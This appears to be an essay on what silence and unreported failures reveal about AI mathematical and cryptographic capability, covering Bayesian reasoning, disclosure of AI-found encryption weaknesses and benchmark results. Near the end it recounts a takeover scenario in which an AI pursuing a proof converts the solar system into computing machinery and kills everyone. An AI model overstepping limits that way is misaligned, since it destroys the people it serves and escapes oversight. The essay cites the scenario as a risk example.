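Warren's claim that the lack of sabotage on the West Coast was an ominous sign superficially resembles Flyorov's reasoning. He made it at a San Francisco hearing about Japanese Americans, whom the US government soon afterwards forced into internment camps. "I believe we are just being lulled into a false sense of security," he said. He expected saboteurs among the Japanese Americans to time their attack as Japan had timed Pearl Harbor.

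*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on Read the Sequences, takes the testimony from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and gives the Bayesian reply. The lack of sabotage was at least as likely without a plot as with one, because saboteurs might well wait, whereas without saboteurs there would certainly be no sabotage by them. Flyorov's case was different because ordinary research would have produced papers.

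Suppose Warren had at first thought there was a 10% chance of a plot, and a 30% chance that any plotters would strike by late February. The absence of sabotage should then have lowered his estimate of the chance of a plot to about 7%. If he had been certain that plotters would wait longer, his estimate should have stayed at 10%, and no assumption about how likely they were to wait would have justified raising it.

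Had there been sabotage, Warren would surely have treated it as evidence of a plot too. He could not consistently count both outcomes in its favour. Let H be the claim that there is a plot and E the event of sabotage. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

so the belief held beforehand is an average of the two beliefs that might follow, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers that go into it. If sabotage would raise the belief, the lack of sabotage must lower it, provided that both outcomes were possible.

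By the same rule, the lack of an announcement does not show that a company must be hiding a proof, although it slightly raises the probability that a secretive developer has a capable model. Suppose a person gives a 10% probability to there being a capable model whose developer would hide a proof, 10% to there being one whose developer would have had an 80% chance of publishing by now, and 80% to there being no capable model. After silence, these become about 11%, 2% and 87%. The probability of a secret capable model rises by one percentage point because silence makes the open one much less likely, while the probability of any capable model falls from 20% to 13%. The person can reasonably say that if there is a capable model, its developer is probably secretive, but concluding that there probably is one would repeat Warren's mistake.

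### What the source would like people to believe

Silence can be much more informative when somebody has declined to answer a question. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* covers such cases with a network of probabilities that includes whether a claim is true, whether the source has the expertise to know, what the source wants people to believe and how strongly, and how much the source needs to be accurate.

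In the model, an unbiased source says what they believe, and so does a biased source when the truth suits them. When it doesn't, the biased source lies if they can get away with it and otherwise says nothing. A listener can therefore infer that a silent expert probably doesn't like the true answer. A source with no expertise may be silent because they don't know the answer.

The researchers tested this on 325 British adults. Each participant read eight dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of a tax reform. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament from outside the finance department. The question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. It was either whether the reform had made the country richer, which a politician from the governing party would like to confirm, or whether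 it had increased the national debt.

Participants treated silence about the good news as a sign that it was false, and silence about the bad news as a sign that it was true. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the minister, and when lying was illegal. A separate group of 49 people estimated the politicians' expertise, biases and need for accuracy in advance. Using these estimates, the network predicted 98% of the variation in the average answers to the eight dialogues. The fit is impressive, but eight averages are few, and the study tested how people interpret silence rather than how often they are right.

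When applied to an AI company, the model gives opposite conclusions for different questions. Suppose a journalist asks whether the company's AI can solve a certain problem, and the company refuses to answer. Assume the company knows the truth, there is a 90% chance it would not dare to lie, and the journalist initially thought there was a 20% chance the AI could solve the problem.

If the question is about the Hodge conjecture, the company would probably like to say yes. Suppose there is an 80% chance of that and a 20% chance that it would rather seem incapable. The probability that it refuses to answer is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if it is capable and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, so a refusal lowers the journalist's belief to about 6%.

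If the question is whether the model can break the encryption that protects bank accounts, a company whose model can't would probably want to say so, and silence can therefore count as evidence that the model can. Swapping the 80% and the 20% makes the ratio 4, so the journalist's belief rises to 50%. If nobody has asked the company, though, it has no occasion to deny anything.

The model leaves out organisations that refuse to answer certain questions as a matter of policy. An intelligence agency that always declines to comment on its codebreaking would do so whether the answer was yes or no, so its refusal would have a ratio of 1. A company can do the same, but only if it also declines to answer when the truth would be reassuring.

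### Harmless proofs and dangerous algorithms

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is safe to publish, although people sometimes say it would threaten encryption because the hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which some encryption relies on. Codebreakers can already assume the hypothesis is true and try any method that depends on it, and a proof would not make those methods work any better.

P versus NP is different because one of its two possible answers could be dangerous. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and a computer can quickly translate every other problem with that property into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Finding a secret key is usually such a problem, since anyone can quickly test a guess. A fast enough algorithm could therefore break nearly all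 the encryption on the internet, including newer kinds meant to resist quantum computers.

An algorithm could be "fast" in the technical sense used here and still take longer than the age of the universe to find a real key. Such an algorithm, or a proof that no fast algorithm exists, would settle the problem without endangering anyone. A developer would have the usual reasons to announce either result, but strong reasons not to announce a practical algorithm.

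In the earlier table, silence after a determined search lowered a 20% belief in capability to 5%, assuming a 95% chance that the developer would announce a solution. If that chance is only 30%, because the solution is a practical codebreaking algorithm, silence lowers the belief only to about 16%. Silence about P versus NP is therefore fairly good evidence that no model has proved that fast algorithms are impossible, but much weaker evidence that no model has found a practical one.

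A developer could also reveal the ability without revealing the method. For example, it could publish the factors of very large numbers that other people had chosen. Everybody would then know that it could break a common kind of encryption, but not how. This would suit a company that wanted the credit without the danger of publishing the method.

### Cryptography in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a course of this kind, although they have given no demonstration.

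On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind the two main US standards for resisting quantum computers. The company had shown the results in advance to several members of a group of cryptographers who review such incidents. The most prominent result is an attack that would need a large quantum computer. Using it against the two standards would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare estimated that the attack needs at least billions of error-corrected quantum bits, while existing machines have only thousands of less reliable ones. Anthropic could therefore publish it without putting anyone's data at risk.

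Rumours started before the papers came out. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees, researchers who claimed to have seen the findings, and alarm among cryptographers.

On 2 December, the NSA urged the operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but they did not name the affected systems. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, was surprised by the warning and called it "quite rare". The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the NSA called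 the discoveries "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

Many people assumed that the warning was about the lattice papers, and a rumour spread that no encryption was safe. As with September's rumour, people had attached a real event to the wrong result. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI that the warning concerned other weaknesses. Researchers at the two companies had found these separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

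Outsiders therefore cannot add these discoveries to the table of lags. Someone who asked on 1 December whether AI had found a serious weakness in the encryption that protects the internet would have found no public report of one. They might reasonably have concluded that it had not, although at least two companies had by then known of such a discovery for weeks, and perhaps months.

That is still far shorter than GCHQ's 24 years. GCHQ had discovered a way to protect messages, and keeping it secret put nobody in danger. Anthropic and OpenAI had discovered weaknesses that somebody else might find and exploit, so they had reason to warn people as well as to hide the details. They also had to protect their own systems, which both companies are now moving to quantum-resistant encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

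Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from what officials and companies do. The NSA asked organisations to list where they use certain algorithms, including the 256-bit elliptic curves common in web browsers, but it still allows some larger curves during the transition. One cryptographer inferred, in a post he called "hastily drafted", that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The security firm Bitsight regards the NSA's list of algorithms as a checklist, not a claim that anything on it is broken. On 3 December, Google's Chrome browser team announced that from 15 March 2027 it will stop trusting certificate authorities that use one of these curves. This is consistent with the cryptographer's guess, but a cautious company might do the same with no more information than he had. Bitcoin also relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Its price rose from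 about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement and fell back the same afternoon, so traders also seem to have been unsure.

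## Fixed tests in place of silence

Companies have good reasons to announce a proof, but few to announce that their model worked on a problem for a week and made no progress. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, complains about this in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his July 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. He writes that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled conditions, and that "successes are announced and failures are not". People who announce a success also often leave out the number of attempts, the computing used, the help from human experts, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

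Unreported failures weaken the argument from silence because outsiders cannot tell a failed attempt from an untried problem. If nobody has reported an AI proof of some conjecture, a company may have run thousands of agents on it for a month, or nobody may ever have given it to a model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has searched thoroughly for a proof with a model, and that the search would succeed 90% of the time if the model were capable of finding one. An observer who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is capable should then lower that estimate to 12% after hearing of no proof. If the observer knew that the search had failed, the estimate could fall to 2.4%. It should stay at 20% if the observer knew that nobody had searched.

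Companies sometimes admit failures. After OpenAI announced its ten solved problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each. Mowshowitz quotes him as adding, "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)." The admission was useful, but Brown did not name the other problems, so nobody could use it to revise their beliefs about any one of them.

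### FrontierMath Erdős

One remedy is to choose the problems in advance, give every model the same budget, and publish all the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this on 1 September 2026 with a test that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Epoch AI makes the attempt itself, Lean checks the proof, and anybody can look up the result, so four of the five steps in the reporting chain are close to certain and only the model's success is in doubt.

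Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, had criticised people for using the whole site to measure AI progress, because many of its problems were obscure and turned out to be easy. For this test he picked 65 of the 652 problems then open, looking for the most interesting and difficult ones, whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. One is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the test includes a separate conjecture for each number. Another problem has two parts, so there are 68 conjectures in total.

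To resolve a conjecture, a model must write a Lean proof that it is true or that it is false. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, without human help and with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It can run code, hand tasks to subagents and search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but it has no internet access. A checker on a separate system confirms that the model has proved the right statement without adding an axiom.

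Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two. It disproved Problem 74, about infinite networks, for $218 in 15 hours, and proved Problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247 in 16 hours. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none.

Astra's budget was larger than the official $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the testers charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each, so they are slightly stronger evidence than failures at $300 would be. Astra also disproved Problem 1 in this run, but the testers left that out of the score because it cost $405.

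Bloom could choose only problems that were still open in August, so the 3% measures how Astra did on important problems that AI had not already solved. The list therefore left out the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model had disproved in May. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had by then solved three to five Erdős problems of the same calibre. Astra would probably have scored higher on a list drawn up a year earlier.

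### More attempts

Epoch AI then gave the same version of Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup. Across all attempts, including the official run, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
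| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five on each, and all of them failed. The attempts cost more than $220,000 altogether, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved. The official run had cost about $20,000.

Problem 1 concerns sets of positive whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections have the same total. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The problem dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra showed that the conjecture is false, because for any fraction, however small, some sets have a largest number below that fraction of 2^n.

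Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is that a network of points and links must contain every tree on k points if its points have more than k − 2 links each on average. A tree is a connected network without loops. Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant", yet two of Astra's three attempts, including the official run, failed to find it. A model's failure to find a proof is therefore not good evidence that any proof must be long or complicated.

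Astra needed a larger budget as well as more attempts. Every successful attempt on Problems 1, 548 and 571 cost over $300, so a strict $300 limit would have stopped all of them. Because Epoch AI varied the number of attempts and the budget together, its figures do not show how much each contributed.

### What a failure is worth

Astra's record suggests that it has about a one in three chance of proving Problem 548 in one attempt. At that rate, a single attempt would fail two times in three, and three attempts would all fail about 30% of the time. The true chance could be well above or below one in three, since three attempts are too few to measure it accurately.

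For a conjecture with no successes at all, one can calculate how high the success rate could plausibly be. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the success rate were any higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The costs below are based on an assumed $300 per attempt.

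| Failed attempts | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $300 |
| 3 | 63% | $900 |
| 5 | 45% | $1,500 |
| 29 | 10% | $8,700 |
| 299 | 1% | $89,700 |

Astra made about three attempts at each of the 56 conjectures it repeatedly failed to solve, so for a typical one the data do not rule out a success rate of 60%. That rate is compatible with the failures, but how likely a person should consider it also depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% probability that Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving some conjecture on each attempt, and an 80% probability that it has no chance. One failure lowers the 20% to 14%, three lower it to 7%, and five lower it to 3%.

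A fixed list is much better at measuring how a model does overall. Claude Fable 5.1 failed once on each of the 68 conjectures. The upper limit on its success rate is still 95% for any single conjecture, but only 4.3% for the average across the list. The test is therefore good evidence that Fable 5.1 rarely resolves conjectures like these for $300. It is weak evidence that the model cannot resolve a particular conjecture, and the argument from silence about a Millennium problem always concerns a particular one.

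Some of the failures may come from the difficulty of formalising a proof rather than finding one. A model that finds a correct argument must still write it in Lean, and may first have to prove standard results that Lean's library lacks. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the disproof depended on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. A model with a $300 budget could solve a problem like that but run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

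### Problems that may have no solution

Two other tests don't need Lean because an ordinary computer program can check the answers. FrontierMath: Open Problems, also from Epoch AI, began in January 2026 with 14 problems and had 50 by August. One problem is to find a polynomial with a certain rare kind of symmetry. A program can quickly check whether a given polynomial has the symmetry, but no known method can find one that does.

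*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems, most of them unsolved. Some require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate, such as an integral equal to about 1.77425. Others require beating a published record or constructing an object that nobody has found. Most leading models score under 10%. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results.

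In both tests, a model can fail because the required answer doesn't exist. The integral may have no exact formula of the permitted kind, and the published record may already be the best possible. A model would get no credit for proving either of these, even though the proof would settle the question. Adamczewski and Bloom report Epoch AI's estimate that between 10% and 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems are unsolvable in the required form. Their test largely avoids this difficulty, because a model can also succeed by proving that a conjecture is false. The exception would be a conjecture that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

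Repeated failures are limited evidence that a model lacks ability if the task might be impossible. If there is a 40% chance that a problem has no solution of the required form, even a perfect solver has a 40% chance of failing, however many times it tries. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot fall below 0.4, so failures can never reduce a 20% belief that the model is a perfect solver to less than 9%. If the chance that the task is impossible is only 10%, the same belief can fall to 2.4%.

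According to *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement of the January version, the organisers wanted the mathematician who contributed each problem to be at least 80% confident that it was solvable as stated. They also refused problems that ask for a counterexample to a conjecture most mathematicians believe. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, no counterexample exists, so a model's failure to find one is not evidence about its ability.

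The checking programs can also be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs might have missed correct solutions. HorizonMath's program checks formulas by comparing up to 20 decimal places, so an accepted answer is very probably right but still needs a proof. Lean checks proofs directly, so an accepted result needs no further proof.

Epoch AI charges for access to its checking programs, and buyers must report any solution that a program accepts. This makes silence more informative, because a company that used the program and succeeded could not keep quiet without breaking its agreement. Buyers don't have to report failures, though, so outsiders still cannot tell how hard a buyer tried.

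### From $300 to several million

The estimated public price of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search, $6.5 million, would buy about 21,700 attempts at $300 each. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a conjecture in one such attempt, five attempts would almost certainly all fail, and 500 would all fail 95% of the time. But 21,700 independent attempts would have an 89% chance of producing at least one proof.

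Ruling out such a low success rate would take about 30,000 failures and $9 million, by the formula above. The large search itself would cost $6.5 million, so a company that wanted to know whether it would succeed would do better to run it.

Even 30,000 failures would be poor evidence if a proof needed more work than a $300 attempt allows. Astra's proof of Problem 571 took 41 hours and $617, and a Millennium problem may need a single line of work hundreds of times longer. OpenAI's agents also shared ideas, which agents working on separate attempts cannot do. But sharing may also hurt, because the agents may all follow the same bad idea.

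FrontierMath: Open Problems has the same limitation. When Epoch AI launched the full version in July, it ran each model four times per problem, with a limit of one million output tokens per run (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026). OpenAI used 130,000 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes. Some of the first models tested, in January, made poor use of even a modest budget. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think sometimes gave up after identifying a problem as open.

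### What happened by the end of October

Some of the conjectures Astra failed to resolve were soon solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, with or without AI, which is 12 more than Astra had resolved. OpenAI's October release, produced by its internal model, accounts for many of the 17.

Astra had failed on 63 conjectures, and within about eight weeks somebody had solved 12 of them, or 19%. Astra had completed at least two attempts on all but seven of the 63, so at least five of the 12 solved conjectures were ones it had failed on repeatedly. These failures were good evidence about what Astra could do on a budget of a few hundred dollars, but much weaker evidence about what AI could do by the autumn.

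A larger budget may not be the main reason. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's average October result cost between $100 and $1,000, about what Epoch AI had spent on each of Astra's attempts. If the Erdős results were typical, OpenAI needed a better model more than a bigger search. Epoch AI's test also required proofs to be written in Lean, but OpenAI did not require this. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results had a complete Lean proof when they were released.

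Other lists of open problems are also changing quickly. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) presents a set of problems from a branch of algebra and counting, and solutions to two of them were published while the paper was being prepared. Later models may learn a published solution from their training data, so testers have to drop the problem or adjust for that possibility. The remaining problems are those no one has solved yet, which makes scores from different months hard to compare.

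### A register of attempts

Fixed tests cover only the attempts that the testers make. Mathematicians would need a public register to find out what everybody else has tried. Tao calls for new places to publish negative and partial results, and mentions an existing registry of formal proofs, which records successes. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommended curated repositories and new ways to track progress. Either proposal could include a record of failures.

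For a failed attempt to be useful as evidence, an entry would need at least the following:

- The exact statement, preferably in Lean. A failure to prove that fluids without an outside force can break down is not a failure on the official Navier–Stokes problem.
- The model and its version. OpenAI switched to a further-trained version during its own search.
- The tokens and money actually spent. As the mistake over Astra's prices shows, the planned budget can be wrong by a factor of two.
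- The number of attempts and how each one ended. A model that gave up after ten minutes provides less evidence than one that worked until its money ran out, and a computer crash provides none.
- The prompts, the tools and any human help, so that other people can judge whether a different approach might work.
- Any partial results, which may make the next attempt easier.

People would also have to register each attempt before starting it. Otherwise they could record only the successes. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reason.

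Companies would object that registering an attempt tips off their rivals. A false rumour about Navier–Stokes was enough to start a search costing millions, and an official entry showing that a rival had begun work on P versus NP would be a much better tip. The register could address this by publishing entries in encrypted form and releasing the key after six months, much as First Proof published encrypted answers to its questions. A company could still try a problem informally and register only if the early results were promising. The register would then make models look more successful than they are, but it would still include failures that nobody reports now.

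Some mathematicians would prefer companies not to make these attempts. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, surveyed mathematicians in September and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The group has good reasons, including a concern that people will publish proofs they do not understand. But if every company agreed, the lack of a reported proof would no longer be evidence about internal models, because companies would not be testing them on these problems.

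OpenAI has not agreed to stop, although it consulted the group about how to publish its results. On 21 September it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems. It released the results on 6 October. Between those dates, a mathematician working on an open problem could not be sure that it was still open.

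OpenAI disclosed how many problems it attempted for the October release, but a mathematician cannot tell from the total whether a particular conjecture was among the roughly 3,600 failures or was never attempted. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so even someone who knew the model had failed on a conjecture would usually not know what it had been asked to do.

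## What an unsolved problem shows about a model

Suppose a developer runs its strongest model on the Hodge conjecture for months, with plenty of computing power, and publishes a full record of the failure. Readers then know that this model, used in this way, did not find a proof. People usually want a broader conclusion, such as that no AI can prove the conjecture, or that AI is not yet anything to worry about.

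### Filling in the claim

A claim that a model cannot solve a problem needs a limit on computation, because without one even a very simple program can prove every provable theorem. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) restates David Hilbert's definition: a proof is a list of statements in which each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A short program could write out every possible list, shortest first, and check each. If the Hodge conjecture has a proof, the program would eventually find it, but the search would take far too long to be practical. If the 76,000 lines of the shortened Riemann proof average 50 characters each, and there are 100 characters to choose from, the number of possible texts of that length has about 7.6 million digits.

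A claim of inability should therefore have a form like this:

On date D, model M, with tools T, human help H and a budget of at most B, has a probability below p of proving statement X.

Jarred Sumner's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August, for example, supports only the claim that an unreleased version of Claude, with 31 million tokens and no mathematical advice, had less than a 95% chance of proving it. That claim still holds. The broader claim that AI can't prove the Riemann hypothesis would make a better headline, but it was false by the middle of November.

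It also matters which model the claim is about. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* argues that when OpenAI's internal model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, OpenAI had not shown that earlier models couldn't have done so. The mathematician Xiao Ma soon got the same disproof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anybody could use. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one of them. The Intrinsic Perspective accepts that some older version could never have found the disproof, but points out that nobody knows which.

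Ma's hint helped a lot, because the answer went against what mathematicians expected. Still, the lack of a disproof before May was poor evidence that public models could not have found one.

### A model alone and a model with a mathematician

Human help is the hardest part of the claim to determine, as the Riemann proof shows. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis, and had tried to learn every tool he might recognise in it. By his account, he saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe."

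Much of what followed was in a branch of number theory where Alpöge says he has little mastery. The argument uses a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using about √X links for a sum over the whole numbers up to X. Alpöge expected that detail alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". So he chose where to look, and Claude did much of the mathematics that he could not have done himself.

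The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, thinks that current AI could not have found the proof without such a partner. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge did not just type in a request and receive the answer. This is true, and it fairly corrects people who credited AI alone, but showing that Alpöge's guidance was useful does not show that it was necessary. The claim that Claude would have failed by itself is another weak argument from silence, because nobody has reported an unguided attempt of similar size. Sumner's run and OpenAI's September search also came before the 6 October result that Alpöge built on.

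Failures by well-guided teams are more informative than failures by models alone. A mathematician can always let the model work alone, so a team can do whatever its model could have done unaided on the same budget. If the best teams fail, the model alone would probably fail too. The reverse does not hold, since a thousand failures by unguided models would not have shown that Alpöge and Claude would fail together.

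The inference also depends on who has access to the model. Suppose that a model could prove the Hodge conjecture, but only with the guidance of one of 20 particular experts. Each expert with access has a 10% chance of having spent the necessary weeks on it, and any such attempt would succeed. If all 20 have access, there is an 88% chance that at least one has made the attempt, and the absence of a proof lowers the probability that the model has this ability from 20% to 3%. But *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) notes that Alpöge was using an unreleased model. If only the developer's staff can use a model, and they include just two of the 20 experts, the chance of an attempt is 19%, and the absence of a proof lowers the probability only to 17%.

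### When the problem is to blame

Even an excellent mathematician will fail on a problem whose shortest proof is too long for anyone to find. A short statement is not guaranteed to have a proof of manageable length. If a computer could calculate a maximum length for the shortest proof of any provable statement, it could also decide whether a statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for all statements, so no program can calculate such a maximum.

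The shortened Riemann proof shows that the length of the first proof found is a poor guide to how long a proof has to be. The original prose version was also shorter than Alpöge had suggested. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called the figure of 250,000 pages a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he had been making the text longer for fun.

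There may also be a far shorter route that doesn't involve AI. Mowshowitz mentions a 940-page manuscript by the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo, who was working on a different proof. Masullo says the manuscript still has problems and is far from ready.

Some problems cannot be settled from the usual axioms of mathematics. One is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets and came first on Hilbert's list in 1900. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that it cannot be disproved from those axioms, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it cannot be proved from them. A perfect reasoner who set out in 1930 to prove or disprove the hypothesis from the axioms would have failed however long they worked. They could have succeeded only by asking instead whether the axioms could settle it, as Gödel and Cohen did. Nobody knows whether any of the remaining Millennium problems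 is like this.

A proof may also need theory that does not yet exist. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes a March interview in which Terence Tao said mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because they were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or that somebody would have to connect two areas that had seemed unrelated. A model that was excellent at combining known methods but never invented a theory would fail on a problem that required new mathematics, though it might still solve most other open problems.

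The Riemann proof looks more like a new connection. Alpöge says it adapts an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settles a simpler, related problem, using tools from another part of number theory. Marcus wrote two days after the release that he had not heard of any new technique or concept in it. Alpöge says some of the ideas are new, but it is too early to say how new because so much of the proof is still unread.

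A problem's difficulty for people is also an unreliable guide to its difficulty for AI. Famous problems are an unusual sample, because dozens of mathematicians have already tried the standard techniques on them. Tao made this point in 2025 in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, where he expected AI to make its first big gains by working through thousands of less prominent conjectures. OpenAI's October release of hundreds of results confirmed his expectation. Testing models only on the Millennium problems would mean using problems on which most of the methods a model learns from published papers have already failed.

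People can also get stuck for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. Some observers think Paul Erdős's authority led people to look in the wrong direction on the unit distance problem, because he believed the best arrangement was already known. A model may inherit some of this bias from papers by people who shared his belief, but it doesn't have to worry about harming its career by pursuing an unfashionable idea.

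An expert may be able to learn more from how a model handles a lesser problem than from the lack of a reported solution to a famous one. Alpöge writes that he worked out a special case of an earlier OpenAI result on the Ehrhart conjecture in geometry. There he saw a difficult type of equation handled accurately and "immediately understood Navier-Stokes was going to fall". He wrote this after the Navier-Stokes problem was resolved, so he may remember being more certain than he was.

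### Danger without a proof

The inference from "no AI can solve a Millennium problem" to "AI is not dangerous" assumes that a dangerous AI could solve one. Events in April 2026 showed that this assumption is false. Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could hack into computer systems, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. No AI resolved a Millennium problem until five months later.

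It is unclear how much of an advance Mythos was. The Intrinsic Perspective points out that existing models could find the newly discovered security flaw that Anthropic used as its leading example if they searched thoroughly enough. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear gain in the ability to find them. But these doubts further weaken the argument from silence. If older models could already find serious flaws, the danger existed even earlier, and people missed it because few had spent much on looking.

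Hacking unsurprisingly came first, because an attacker can try thousands of programs and break into the weakest, while someone trying to prove the Hodge conjecture cannot switch to an easier one.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a certain model is a dangerous hacker, and that a dangerous hacker would have a 5% chance of having solved a Millennium problem by now, while any other model would have a 1% chance. The absence of a solution then lowers the 30% only to about 29%, so a person worried about hacking should test the model for it directly.

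An unsolved problem is also poor evidence that a model lacks general ability. Perelman is the only person to have solved a Millennium problem without AI, and nobody concludes that everyone else lacks general intelligence. Solving one would not establish general ability either. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) still calls GPT-6 narrow, because it can solve Millennium problems but "can't be my video editor". Patel uses AI every day and has argued for over a year that models are less productive because of their limited ability to learn on the job.

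### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

Some people had argued in the other direction, that an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis would be a sign of danger. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later checked Alpöge's files, said in 2024 that an AI that could prove it "is not one I'd want to meet". He added that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's problems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, made the fullest case after Alpöge's announcement. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said that people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other mathematical result.

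There are fewer such warnings on record than this suggests. Much of the older writing about AI risk used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a harmless-sounding request to a machine that is already immensely powerful, not as a test of whether such a machine has arrived. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario, possibly from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which somebody asks an AI to prove the hypothesis and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing machinery, killing everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Häggström wanted to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as another early warning, but found on rereading it that Alexander's example was P versus NP.

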